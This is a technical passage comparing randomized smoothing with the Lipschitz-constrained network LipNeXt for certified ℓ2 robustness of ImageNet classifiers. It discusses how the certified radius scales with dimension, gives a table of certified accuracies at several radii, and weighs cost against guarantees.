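On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. A certificate from 100,000 votes can reach a radius of at most 3.8σ, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and noise that strong would obscure most of the image.

Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the certified ℓ2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified ℓ∞ radius can stay the same, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and √d also doubles.

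High dimension does limit the certified radius when the region that the network assigns to a class is small. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates that for a bounded region, the certified radius first grows with σ, then shrinks to zero, and that its peak falls as the dimension d rises. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 10 around the image, noise of length σ√d carries most noisy copies out of it once σ exceeds about 0.18 on CIFAR-10 or 0.026 on ImageNet. The class then loses the vote even on the unmodified image.

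### Smoothing and LipNeXt on ImageNet

At ℓ2 radius 1, smoothing certifies about twice as many ImageNet images as the best deterministic method. The table compares smoothed networks at σ = 0.5 with LipNeXt, which has two billion weights. The MACER scores come from Zhai and colleagues, and the scores for the other smoothed networks come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
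|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 53.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| MACER | 64% | 53% | 43% | 31% |
| Consistency | 55.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| SmoothMix | 54.6% | 50.0% | 43.4% | 37.8% |
| LipNeXt | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |

The gap is far too large to come from small test samples. None of the smoothed networks in the table uses a diffusion model, so smoothing's real lead is probably larger. Smoothing also needs much smaller networks. Cohen, Salman and Zhai and their colleagues all used ResNet-50, which has about 26 million weights, roughly an eightieth as many as LipNeXt. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% even at its smaller target radius of 36/255, or 0.14, while Zhai and colleagues list a SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.25 that certifies 56% at the larger radius of 0.5.

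Smoothing probably does better because it leaves the base network unconstrained. LipNeXt has to fit a thousand classes with layers that never amplify a change in their input, and its clean accuracy of 41.0% suggests that this constraint is its main disadvantage. A smoothed network has to recognise noisy photographs, which ordinary architectures can learn to do fairly well.

LipNeXt certifies the network's own answer with one evaluation, and the guarantee is certain apart from rounding errors. Smoothing's certificate takes 100,000 evaluations and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies to an ideal majority vote, which the deployed system can only estimate from a sample. Brau and colleagues point out that greater confidence requires more computation. A user who needs an immediate answer with a proof therefore has reason to accept LipNeXt's lower accuracy, while smoothing suits cases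 where certification can run offline and a small, known error rate is tolerable.
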